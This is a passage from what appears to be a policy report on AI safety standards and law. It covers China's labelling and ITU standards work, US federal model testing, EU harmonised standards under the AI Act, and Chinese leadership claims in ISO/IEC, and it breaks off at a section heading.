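China can skip most of these steps, because its standardization law provides for mandatory national standards. They carry the code GB, while recommended ones carry GB/T. Companies may not make, sell, import or provide anything that fails a mandatory standard.

China's standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025 alongside a regulation that requires the labels. It covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Some labels must be visible or audible to users, and others go in the file's metadata, where a platform's software can find them. On an image, the lettering must be at least 5% as high as the shorter side, so an image of 1,000 by 800 pixels needs letters at least 40 pixels high. An inspector can check this in seconds. A label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. Audio can carry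 a spoken notice or the letters "AI" in Morse code.

The labelling standard is binding and easy to test, but it covers very little of what people mean by safe AI. For example, a fake video of a bank manager asking for a customer's password would meet the standard if its label were in large enough letters.

The standard for generative AI services, with its 31 risks and 90% threshold, deals with more dangerous material but is only recommended. However, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who draw on the standard's requirements, so these companies can't easily ignore it. The mandatory standard for AI agents that China began drafting in July 2026 would remove the ambiguity about whether companies must comply, at least for agents.

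### Federal testing in the United States

The United States has no general federal law requiring developers to pass a safety test before releasing a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary arrangement. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials measure the models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

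Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Access returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but the government had asked for a limited one. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the government had cleared the model for a broad launch by 8 July.

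*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so the two articles count as one opinion. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

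"Licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on developers, though it exaggerates how orderly the system is. A normal licensing law forbids release without permission, publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants appeal. The executive order does none of this. The case for the term rests on what the government did to two companies in one month. Only Anthropic faced a legal order, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to a request because it had just seen a competitor lose public access to its best models.

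The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not release the document or the testing metrics, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

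Developers therefore face a test that outsiders can't examine. The test may also lack a rule for passing, since the order uses the benchmark to select models for government review and sets no score at which a model is safe to release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the voluntary design could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

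The choice of agency matters here as much as the choice between ISO and the ITU. NIST had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major models before and after release. The order gives the main decision to the NSA and a consultative role to NIST. An intelligence agency will naturally treat safety as a question of hacking and national security, so a model that gave dangerous medical advice could score very low on its benchmark for those risks.

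### Treaties and declarations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and binds only the states that ratify it. Those states must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each can decide how. For private companies, a state can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. The convention does not cover national defence.

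Two countries could therefore ratify the convention and treat the same model differently without either necessarily being in breach. A later agreement could add precise limits. Cihon points to the ozone treaties, where the Montreal Protocol followed a general convention. The protocol set dates and percentages for cutting specific chemicals, but governments could measure how much of each chemical their factories produced.

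The UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI and the Bletchley Declaration do not bind states or contain tests. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* attributes the influence of such international frameworks, which nobody can enforce, to coordination and legitimacy. A resolution can still provide wording for a national law or a treaty.

### Why few texts are both binding and testable

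The table below uses the five-part test for a testable requirement and sorts each text by its current legal force. Some placements are debatable, particularly in the middle row.

| Legal force | Testable | Not testable, or not by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Binding directly | China's labelling standard; the AI Act's computing threshold | Council of Europe convention, once in force and for states that ratify; the AI Act's high-risk requirements, without standards to supply the tests; California's frontier AI law |
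| Voluntary, but with legal or practical consequences | China's generative AI standard; ISO/IEC 42001, as a test of a company | NIST framework; the US federal testing framework |
| Not binding | ISO/IEC 24029-2, once the user sets the limits | UN resolution 78/265; Bletchley Declaration; ISO/IEC 22989; ITU F.748.44 |

The two entries at the top left both use simple measures. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Regulators can count these, but the total is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed international agreements with thresholds from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$, a ten-thousandfold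 difference. Supporters of such thresholds usually see them as a way to choose which models need closer inspection.

The science doesn't yet support closer inspection. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers don't yet know how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that small changes to a prompt can alter the results. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government and has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Making one of these tests compulsory by law would mean fining or clearing companies on weak evidence.

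Even a good test may be hard to use in law. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Righetti's argument that a model unable to answer difficult biology questions probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but a model that answers them correctly isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti would look for tests that could persuade policymakers to halt development, such as a trial of whether novices can carry out the work with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed an AI treaty, would instead make developers prove that their models are safe. A committee can't settle this disagreement by improving the test, because an inconclusive result would let a model through under Righetti's approach but keep it off the market under Miotti and Wasil's.

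There is also a political reason. Legislatures and diplomats can create obligations but seldom write test methods. Standards bodies can write those methods, but they have no power to make anyone use them. A text becomes both binding and testable when somebody ties an obligation to a test method, and by then companies can work out who will fail. A developer with a 2% failure rate may support a general duty to be safe but oppose a 1% limit. It can oppose the limit in the legislature, but it may have more success in the standards committee, where fewer people are watching and the vote may be only on a draft that isn't binding yet.

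## Why the European Union is writing its own AI standards

The AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, to manage risks, keep records and make their systems accurate and robust. It leaves most of the detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. They can adopt standards that ISO and the IEC have already published, and they plan to in some areas. But the first standard to gain legal effect under the Act is a new European text, on a subject that ISO/IEC 42001 already covered.

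### From request to citation

The process begins with a request from the European Commission, which sent the first one for AI on 22 May 2023, before the Act was law. *European standardization in flux*, by Hennessy and Mügge, lists the request's ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission replaced the request in June 2025 to match the final Act.

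JTC 21 then drafts the standards. In November 2025, Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 projects there, finished or in progress, of which 31 were meant to become harmonised standards. European Commission officials attend as observers. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven officials were registered with the committee. It said they explain the law and can warn that a draft is likely to fail the Commission's review, but have no vote and don't write the text.

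The Commission assesses each finished standard. It often hires consultants for this, but for AI it relies on its own staff and its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre. Their checklist covers whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can then object, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

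Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that meets a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only those that the standard covers. Meeting a cited standard on quality management therefore doesn't help the maker of a recruitment program show that the program is accurate.

### Adopting a text or writing a new one

CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO or IEC standard, with or without changes, or write their own, which they call "home-grown". Adoption suits companies that sell worldwide, because they can follow one text everywhere. Hennessy and Mügge found that about 20 of SC 42's projects overlapped with the European work plan and could contribute to harmonised standards, so the EU has not abandoned ISO.

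An international text is useful for this purpose only if it does what the Act requires. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and the Joint Research Centre reviewed all the draft harmonised standards. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It found that the two differed fundamentally in how they understand risk and in what the management system is for. A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue objectives it has chosen itself, whereas an Article 17 system exists to make sure that the company's products comply with the law.

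This different idea of risk is a good reason not to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, but a weaker reason to write a new standard, since CEN and CENELEC could have adopted it with European amendments. However, amending it might have saved little work, because much of the text would have been affected.

The result was EN 18286, called prEN 18286 in draft. The newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by adamleonsmith, describes it as home-grown and as the first of the Act's harmonised standards to reach public enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it contains requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector.

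EN 18286 adds a direct link to the duties in Article 17, which include testing a system before and after development, monitoring it once it is on the market and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The European consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write EN 18286, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that the standard also covers human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can build on their existing system, because BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* maps the Act's obligations to it.

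Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is a process standard, so the maker of the recruitment program would have to find the required level of accuracy elsewhere. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 can hardly meet that condition, because Article 17 calls for a management system, which belongs to a company. The standards on accuracy, robustness and data will show more clearly whether JTC 21 can write testable requirements for AI systems.

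### Late standards and later duties

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August. Their members approved EN 18286 in June 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, nearly 41 months after the first request. A week later, the European Parliament's research service reported in *AI Act* that the other requested standards were still in development.

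By then the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to apply.

| Step | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | One cited in October 2026 |
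| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Began on schedule |

The Omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities. It argues that companies would have faced much higher costs without standards or guidance. This is plausible for a small software firm, which would have had to invent its own way of complying and hope that regulators accepted it. But the Act's duties never depended on the standards, which were always an optional way of meeting them. The delay at CEN and CENELEC still helped persuade legislators to approve the postponement, which neither body had the power to order.

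None of this shows that anyone in JTC 21 delayed the work on purpose. Writing standards on fundamental rights is new and difficult, and CEN and CENELEC had adopted special measures to go faster. But opponents of a duty can see from the postponement what they could gain from a slow committee. The new dates are fixed, so another missed deadline wouldn't change them automatically, but companies could make the same argument again in 2027.

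The delay will have some lasting effects. The high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to private employers indefinitely. Under the original timetable, the program would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

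Critics of the Act are also unhappy with the postponement. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time. On that view, better standards would help companies meet requirements that legislators should have reduced.

### Why the Commission hasn't written the standards itself

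As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission may do this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is already cited or expected within a reasonable time. A company that doesn't follow the specifications has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

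The missed deadline of August 2025 gave the Commission an arguable case for using this power. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it was concerned by the delay but had no plans for common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

Kerry had urged such restraint in 2024, warning that common specifications would let the Commission insert its own will into a consensus-based process. Legislators had already narrowed the Commission's power to issue them in the final Act. The Commission may also have lacked the staff to write specifications itself. Reviewing the drafts took about a dozen officials, and writing them would presumably have taken far more. JTC 21 has over 1,000 experts.

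The Commission has not used its power to write common specifications, and the Omnibus cited their absence as another reason for postponing the duties. The power can still be useful as a threat, because companies in JTC 21 have a reason to compromise if they believe that the Commission will write a stricter text when they fail to agree. They may doubt that it will, since two deadlines have been missed without any such text.

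### The Code of Practice

The Commission bypassed the standards bodies for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. By October 2026 it still had not requested any standards for them. Instead it organised a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025 with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. National standards bodies had no vote on it. The Act's rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported, while the high-risk rules were on hold pending their standards.

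The company with the cyberattack test could use this route without finding a national sponsor. The Code asks developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of cyberattacks, so the company could include its test in its safety framework and try to persuade the Commission's AI Office that the test is adequate. But competitors wouldn't have to use the same test.

Codes of practice were quicker to produce but provide less legal certainty. The Omnibus describes them as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they create no presumption of conformity. Developers can still rely on an approved code to help demonstrate compliance, or they can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and demonstrate it another way.

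The Code is also open to interpretation. One of its commitments requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses standard methods of legal interpretation to work out what this commitment means, and supplies a checklist. An auditor could use the checklist to see who is responsible for a risk, but not to measure how dangerous a model is.

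### Standards as part of EU law

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice help explain why the Commission pays such close attention to these texts. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building, and the case involved a harmonised standard for such stone. The court held that the standard was part of EU law even though a private body had written it, so EU judges could interpret it. It also expected the Commission to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

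The Commission therefore shares responsibility for the content of any standard it cites. If it cited an ISO/IEC text based on a misreading of the Act, the mistake would have legal effect in Europe. The risk is smaller with a text from JTC 21, where the national standards bodies of the EU and the European Economic Area have the decisive vote.

The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerned access to harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies, and it had refused because of copyright. Euronews (2024) reported that the court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. People should be able to read rules that legally affect them without buying a copy.

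The Commission interprets the judgment narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards it has cited, which have included EN 18286 since October 2026. It does not accept the same duty for drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, which have no legal effect. DIN (2026) listed the draft of EN 18286 at prices from €149.80. The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry but can't follow the arguments in the working group that produced it.

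Free access also complicates adoption, because standards bodies depend on sales. If the Commission cites a European copy of an ISO/IEC standard, people may be able to get the text free from the Commission, while ISO and the IEC sell it everywhere else. The two organisations could then be less willing to let Europe adopt their work, which would leave JTC 21 with more to write.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that accuses large technology companies of dominating JTC 21, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the two judgments required openness during drafting, including publishing minutes and naming the experts' employers. The Commission replied that it held no documents showing who employed the experts and that releasing drafting papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

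In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision settles the complaint about the Commission's conduct, but only the court could decide whether EU law requires more openness.

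### Political choices and technical knowledge

The campaigners' deeper objection is that private bodies are making political decisions about people's rights. Hennessy and Mügge give the example of deciding how much bias may remain in a system that a company sells, which they consider an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies. Defenders of this arrangement reply that legislators lack the knowledge to write technical rules and can't revise a law each time the technology changes.

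Each side gets something right, as the example of a recruitment program shows. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two regions, and 500 are qualified in the first region but 200 in the second. In both regions, the program invites 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones to interview.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants invited | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants invited | 100 | 160 |
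| Share of those invited who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The program makes errors at the same rate in both regions, so one committee could call it fair. Another could object that an invitation is much weaker evidence of ability for a candidate from region B, and that employers may learn to distrust those candidates. Adjusting the program can't satisfy both committees. As long as the regions differ in the share of qualified applicants and the program invites some unqualified people, equal error rates will make invitations less reliable in one region than in the other.

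Legislators need experts to tell them about this conflict, because a law that demanded both kinds of equality would be impossible to obey. But the mathematics doesn't show which kind matters more or how large a gap the law should allow, and engineers have no special authority on those questions. The defence based on expertise is therefore much stronger for methods of measurement than for thresholds.

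The Commission responds that it reviews every standard and that Parliament and member states can object. These are real safeguards, but formal objections can come only after a standard is cited, and the Commission says it can't interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements. If the Act doesn't specify which kind of fairness it requires, either choice might pass the review. Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has strong means of controlling the standards bodies, but that using them risks damaging the legitimacy of European standardisation. Their ten interviews were off the record, which makes parts of this account hard to check.

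Legislators can make some of these choices themselves. The Omnibus bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and didn't depend on a standard being ready. When a system isn't intended for this purpose but could foreseeably be used for it, the provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The Omnibus suggests several, including filters and training a model to refuse, but it doesn't specify how often a filter may fail.

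## China's work in the ITU and ISO/IEC

The EU writes its own AI standards and gives them legal effect at home. China also writes standards at home, but it takes many of its ideas to international bodies. In November 2026, officials said that China was leading the development of 78 international AI standards. These appear to be in ISO and the IEC, where China has one vote, and few seem to be mainly about safety. Critics worry more about Chinese influence in the ITU.

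### From a national committee to Geneva

A Chinese developer with its own version of the cyberattack test would have two main routes for promoting it abroad, each under a different ministry. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR, 市场监管总局) oversees China's work in ISO and the IEC, including the agency that casts China's vote there. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT, 工信部) represents China in the ITU.

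To reach ISO, the developer would start in the national committee that mirrors SC 42. Companies and state institutes discuss drafts there, often for a Chinese standard first. SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes one of these discussions. On 1 June, more than 70 experts from Huawei, iFlytek, three MIIT research institutes and other organisations met to discuss how to grade the intelligence of AI devices. If the committee supports an idea, China can propose it to SC 42 with a Chinese project leader and a first draft. Other countries then vote on it like any other proposal.

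MIIT coordinates Chinese positions at the ITU through a domestic group. One of the ministry's institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), leads much of the AI work. The developer could also submit the test directly as a sector member. MIIT's *中国代表团在国际电联2026年全权代表大会期间举行招待会* (2026) reports more than 150 Chinese member organisations and nearly 1,000 Chinese experts who take part in ITU meetings and activities each year. These figures cover all ITU work, including radio spectrum and satellites.

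The ITU suits this arrangement because a ministry can represent a member state while the telecoms companies it regulates take part as sector members. Developing countries have the same vote as rich ones, and some write ITU Recommendations into their own rules because they have few standards experts. China supports 14 ITU projects for developing countries, some of them on AI. But because a single state can block a text under the ITU's traditional approval process, China benefits most when other governments consider a subject too technical to dispute.

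In 2021, China's Communist Party and government issued the National Standardization Development Outline, which calls for a more active role in international standards work. Eighteen ministries and other organisations signed a plan for carrying it out, 市场监管总局's *贯彻实施《国家标准化发展纲要》行动计划（2024—2025年）* (2024). The main document for AI is MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). It set a target of helping to develop more than 20 international AI standards by 2026, according to Shenzhen Daily's *China to set 50 new standards* (2024).

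### What the 78 standards are

The 78 standards consist of 29 general standards and 49 for particular industries, according to *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026), which reported on SAMR's press conference of 24 November. SAMR presented both groups as ISO and IEC work. An MIIT official described China's ITU standards separately in *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (经济日报, 2026), a state newspaper's account of the same programme.

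Officials said that China was leading the "development" of these standards, a term that covers everything from new projects to finished texts. The projects they mentioned were at very different stages, and some may not be among the 78.

| Subject | Reported stage |
|---|---|
| Managing the quality of AI training data (ISO/IEC 5259-4) | Published in 2024 |
| Predicting when industrial equipment will need maintenance, Part 1 | Published |
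| Affective computing, which detects or responds to emotions | Final draft |
| AI in running smart cities | Approved as a project |
| Addressing the risks of generative AI | In drafting |
| Security of services that run large models | Proposed |

Nobody at the press conference seems to have defined "leading". In ISO and the IEC, it would normally mean that a country proposed the project or supplied its project leader or editor. An editor has influence because others have to argue against wording already in the draft. But the editor must record what the working group agrees, and national bodies can still reject the result. "Leading" 78 standards therefore doesn't give China control over their content or guarantee that all 78 will be published.

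China has many experts in the working groups. Sun Wei, a SAMR official, told China Central Television that China had nearly 400 experts in ISO and IEC work on AI and 155 registrations across all of SC 42's working groups. The 155 may count someone who joins two groups twice, but it is still a large number for one of 49 participating members in a subcommittee with just over 800 experts.

The 78 are almost four times the 2024 target of 20, but the comparison is unreliable because the target was for taking part in standards work, while the 78 counts work that China leads. The total also includes work that began before the target existed. China's share of SC 42's work is smaller than the total suggests. Even if all 29 general standards were in SC 42, China would lead fewer than a third of the 101 published and active projects that the subcommittee listed in 2025. Some of the 29 are not in SC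 42, since a separate subcommittee on user interfaces handles affective computing.

Officials also said that EU bodies had adopted the data-quality standard as an important technical reference for assessing compliance (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). European standards bodies adopt many ISO/IEC texts, but the Commission hasn't cited this one, so it has no legal effect under the AI Act.

### A testing system for foundation models

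CAICT is trying to turn F.748.44, the ITU's published benchmark for foundation models, into a working service. The standard lists the properties to measure but has no apparent pass mark. A testing system also needs a bank of questions, software to score the answers and someone to run it. At the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, supporters launched an international initiative to build these together. Stokel-Walker reported that CAICT was leading the effort and that its backers called the system global public infrastructure.

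The operator of such a system could have more influence than the people who wrote the standard. Suppose model A scores 90 on each of the benchmark's four abilities and 60 on both reliability and robustness, while model B scores 75 on the abilities and 85 on the other two. A wins 80 to 78.3 if all six properties count equally, but B wins 80 to 75 if reliability and robustness together make up half the total. If F.748.44 leaves the weights open, the operator could reverse the ranking without changing the standard.

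That is a reason to watch who chooses the questions and weights, and it would apply equally to an American operator. The initiative is open to other countries in principle, and its scores have no legal force unless a government or buyer gives them some. The ITU also has ties to other bodies. Its work programme for the companion standard, F.748.77, lists SC 42 and an IEEE committee on AI as liaisons.

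### The focus group on embodied AI

The ITU's focus group on embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other physical machines, attracted attention at the July summit but was created earlier. ITU's *TSB Circular 120* (2026) says that the managers of Study Group 21, which handles multimedia, agreed on 19 February to create the group, and it held its first meeting online in May. During the summit, the ITU announced a different group, on how people and AI agents prove their identity, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents*.

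Yuntao Wang of CAICT chairs the embodied-AI group, with vice-chairs from South Korea and India. Its third meeting took place in Hangzhou in October. Nearly 400 experts from 43 countries, including the United States and Britain, attended (张 and 崔, 2026, *43国专家齐聚杭州 合力推进具身智能国际标准建设*).

China's preparations at home and abroad are closely linked. MIIT set up a committee on humanoid robots and embodied AI in December 2025, two months before the ITU group, according to a notice from Tianyi Digital Life, a company on the committee. During the week of the Hangzhou meeting, CAICT released a report on embodied AI in Chinese at a domestic conference and in English at the ITU group's workshop (第一财经, *中国信通院人工智能所联合发布《具身智能发展报告（2026年）》*, 2026).

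The group's terms of reference mention safety, human oversight and criteria for assessing safety and reliability, but none of its nine working groups has "safety" in its title. ITU's list includes one group on human alignment and interaction, one on evaluation, and others on architecture, data, models, connectivity and industrial uses.

In a connectivity group project typical of much of this work, China Mobile, a state-owned operator, is leading a text on how robots should divide computing between themselves, nearby equipment and distant data centres. The approach would use existing fibre networks, which China Mobile already knows how to build. The company says in *中国移动牵头服务于具身智能的云边端协同ITU-T国际标准立项* (赵, 苏 and 唐, 2026) that it wants to strengthen its voice in international standards, and it calls the text an international standard. That is premature, because Study Group 21 would have to take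 up the text before it could become a Recommendation.

### Facial recognition and New IP

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Critics objected that the proposals described how governments and companies might use the technology as well as how equipment should connect. In June 2019 the ITU had already approved a Recommendation on smart street lights, which the newspaper linked to video monitoring.

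Capelouto writes in *Token diplomacy* (2026) that Chinese companies helped shape the UN's standards on facial recognition and surveillance, and that many developing countries adopted those standards. This supports the view that ITU texts can spread without a treaty or much public debate. But Capelouto doesn't name the countries, so it's hard to say how much the standards changed what those countries bought. A government that had already chosen Chinese cameras might have adopted a matching standard afterwards.

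In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and MIIT asked the ITU's standardization advisers to consider New IP, a more ambitious proposal for redesigning the internet's basic protocols. They argued that future uses such as remote surgery and holographic calls would need guaranteed limits on delay and stronger built-in security. Critics feared that the design would give governments and network operators more control over who could connect.

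Such a proposal would normally go to the IETF, which maintains the Internet Protocol. In March 2020 the IETF told the ITU that it saw no evidence that the existing protocols couldn't evolve to meet these needs, and warned against duplicating its work. The United States and European governments also objected. New IP never became an ITU Recommendation. Huawei later promoted some similar features as "IPv6+", which builds on the existing protocol.

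Before Huawei proposed New IP, one of its employees chaired an ITU focus group on future networks. This role helped Huawei develop its ideas and find supporters, but Huawei couldn't get the proposal approved once other governments paid attention.

### Does this amount to forum shopping?

Calling a proposal forum shopping requires evidence that another body could have handled it and that the sponsor avoided that body because it expected a worse result there. New IP, which Huawei took to the ITU, is the strongest case. Huawei already had access to the IETF, where it was one of the most active companies, but there it would have had to persuade engineers who had spent decades improving the existing protocols.

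The embodied-AI group is a weaker case of forum shopping. ISO already has a robotics committee that writes safety standards, and the ITU group's formal subject is embodied AI "for multimedia technologies". That wording brings robots within Study Group 21's mandate, even though the embodied-AI group also discusses factories and electricity grids. But CAICT may have chosen the ITU only because it has contacts there. An ITU team had also compared several options in late 2025, including building on an existing draft, so the focus group wasn't a sudden attempt to bypass ISO.

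China's work in ISO and the IEC is harder to explain as forum shopping, because a country that wanted to define AI safety only where states have the most control would probably not start there. SC 42 has an American chair and secretariat, and a third of its members can stop a Chinese project, yet China took its guide to generative AI risks to that committee. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), China drafted the guide with several other countries in response to dangers such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with harmful training data.

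| | ISO/IEC | IEEE | ITU |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Chinese participants enter | Through the national body | Directly, as individuals or organisations | Through MIIT or as sector members |
| Scale | 78 AI standards led; nearly 400 AI experts | No comparable official count | More than 150 members and nearly 1,000 experts a year, on all subjects |
| Examples of AI work | Data quality, generative AI risks, smart cities | Federated learning | Testing foundation models, embodied AI |

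The IEEE example is a guide to federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays with its separate owners. WeBank, a Chinese online bank, led the work, and IEEE published the guide in 2021. CAICT knows about these alternatives, since 呼, 杨 and colleagues (2025) at the institute surveyed AI standards in all four organisations.

China works on different subjects in the ITU than in ISO and the IEC, but the differences mostly match what each body does. Its ITU work leans toward networks, platforms and tests of AI products, while its ISO and IEC work covers data, risk and industrial uses. The ministries' existing roles also offer a simpler explanation than strategy. MIIT deals with the ITU and SAMR with ISO, so each may take proposals to the organisation where it already has a seat. From outside, this division of labour is hard to distinguish from a plan to pick the most favourable forum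 for each subject. Evidence that China had softened a safety text rejected by one body before submitting it to another would help to distinguish the two, but no such case is known for AI.

Officials haven't said what share of the work concerns safety. Of the 78 standards, 49 (63%) are for particular industries. The other 29 also cover data governance and interface design, so safety work would make up less than 37% of the total if it were confined to them, though industry standards can also contain safety requirements. Officials described about a dozen projects in some detail, and only two were mainly about safety or security: the guide to generative AI risks and the proposal on services that run large models. They chose these examples to impress an audience, so the true share could be higher or lower. In the ITU, the titles that AI Standards Hub lists near F.748.44 mostly concern applications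 and platforms, such as software that writes code or monitors drivers, though the list doesn't identify who proposed them.

### A plan, or other people's absence

Good evidence supports the view that China has a plan to shape the rules. China set numerical targets, organised committees at home to match those abroad, and now describes its role as moving from active participation to leadership. Arnaud Taddei, an executive at the American company Broadcom who chairs the ITU's security study group, said of the Chinese in July 2026, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves". A US State Department spokesperson went further, telling Capelouto that Chinese partnerships lead to dependence and "substandard Chinese technical standards".

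But planning is normal in standards work. NIST writes "zero drafts" so that American delegates can arrive with a text, and the EU has its own committee for standards that support its laws. Taddei also complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. Neither the leaders of the main American AI laboratories nor senior Trump administration officials came to the July summit, though Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented. Texts drafted under Chinese leadership can also win wide support. Capelouto reports that China led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving and that all the major car-making powers supported them.

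The two readings are compatible, since a country can plan carefully and still succeed mainly because others stay away. New IP failed after engineers and governments outside China opposed it, while the surveillance standards met less organised resistance and went further. Anyone from an ITU member country can join the embodied-AI group for free, and its term ends in May 2027 unless Study Group 21 extends it. Critics who want a working group on robot safety can still join and ask for one.

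## United States efforts to limit the role of the UN and the ITU

American officials have complained about Chinese influence in the ITU for years, but on AI they have also tried to limit what the ITU may do. A government that expects to lose in a body can try to narrow the body's mandate, so that the question stays in places where it expects to do better. A narrower mandate saves effort because American delegates can object that a subject is out of scope instead of arguing against each unwelcome draft in each study group. If the ITU could work only on AI that improves telecoms networks, a delegate could oppose the company's cyberattack test without discussing its merits.

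The United States has difficulty limiting the ITU's mandate because the members who would outvote it on a subject also decide the mandate. But delegates at ITU conferences usually look for consensus, and if they can't agree on a change, the existing resolution stands, so it is easier to stop a mandate from growing than to shrink it. At the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest, according to the American business association USCIB, US negotiators managed to "hold the line" against larger changes to the ITU's resolution on Internet Protocol networks. They had a better opportunity with AI, because the ITU had no plenipotentiary resolution on it yet and they could help write the first one.

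### Resolution 214

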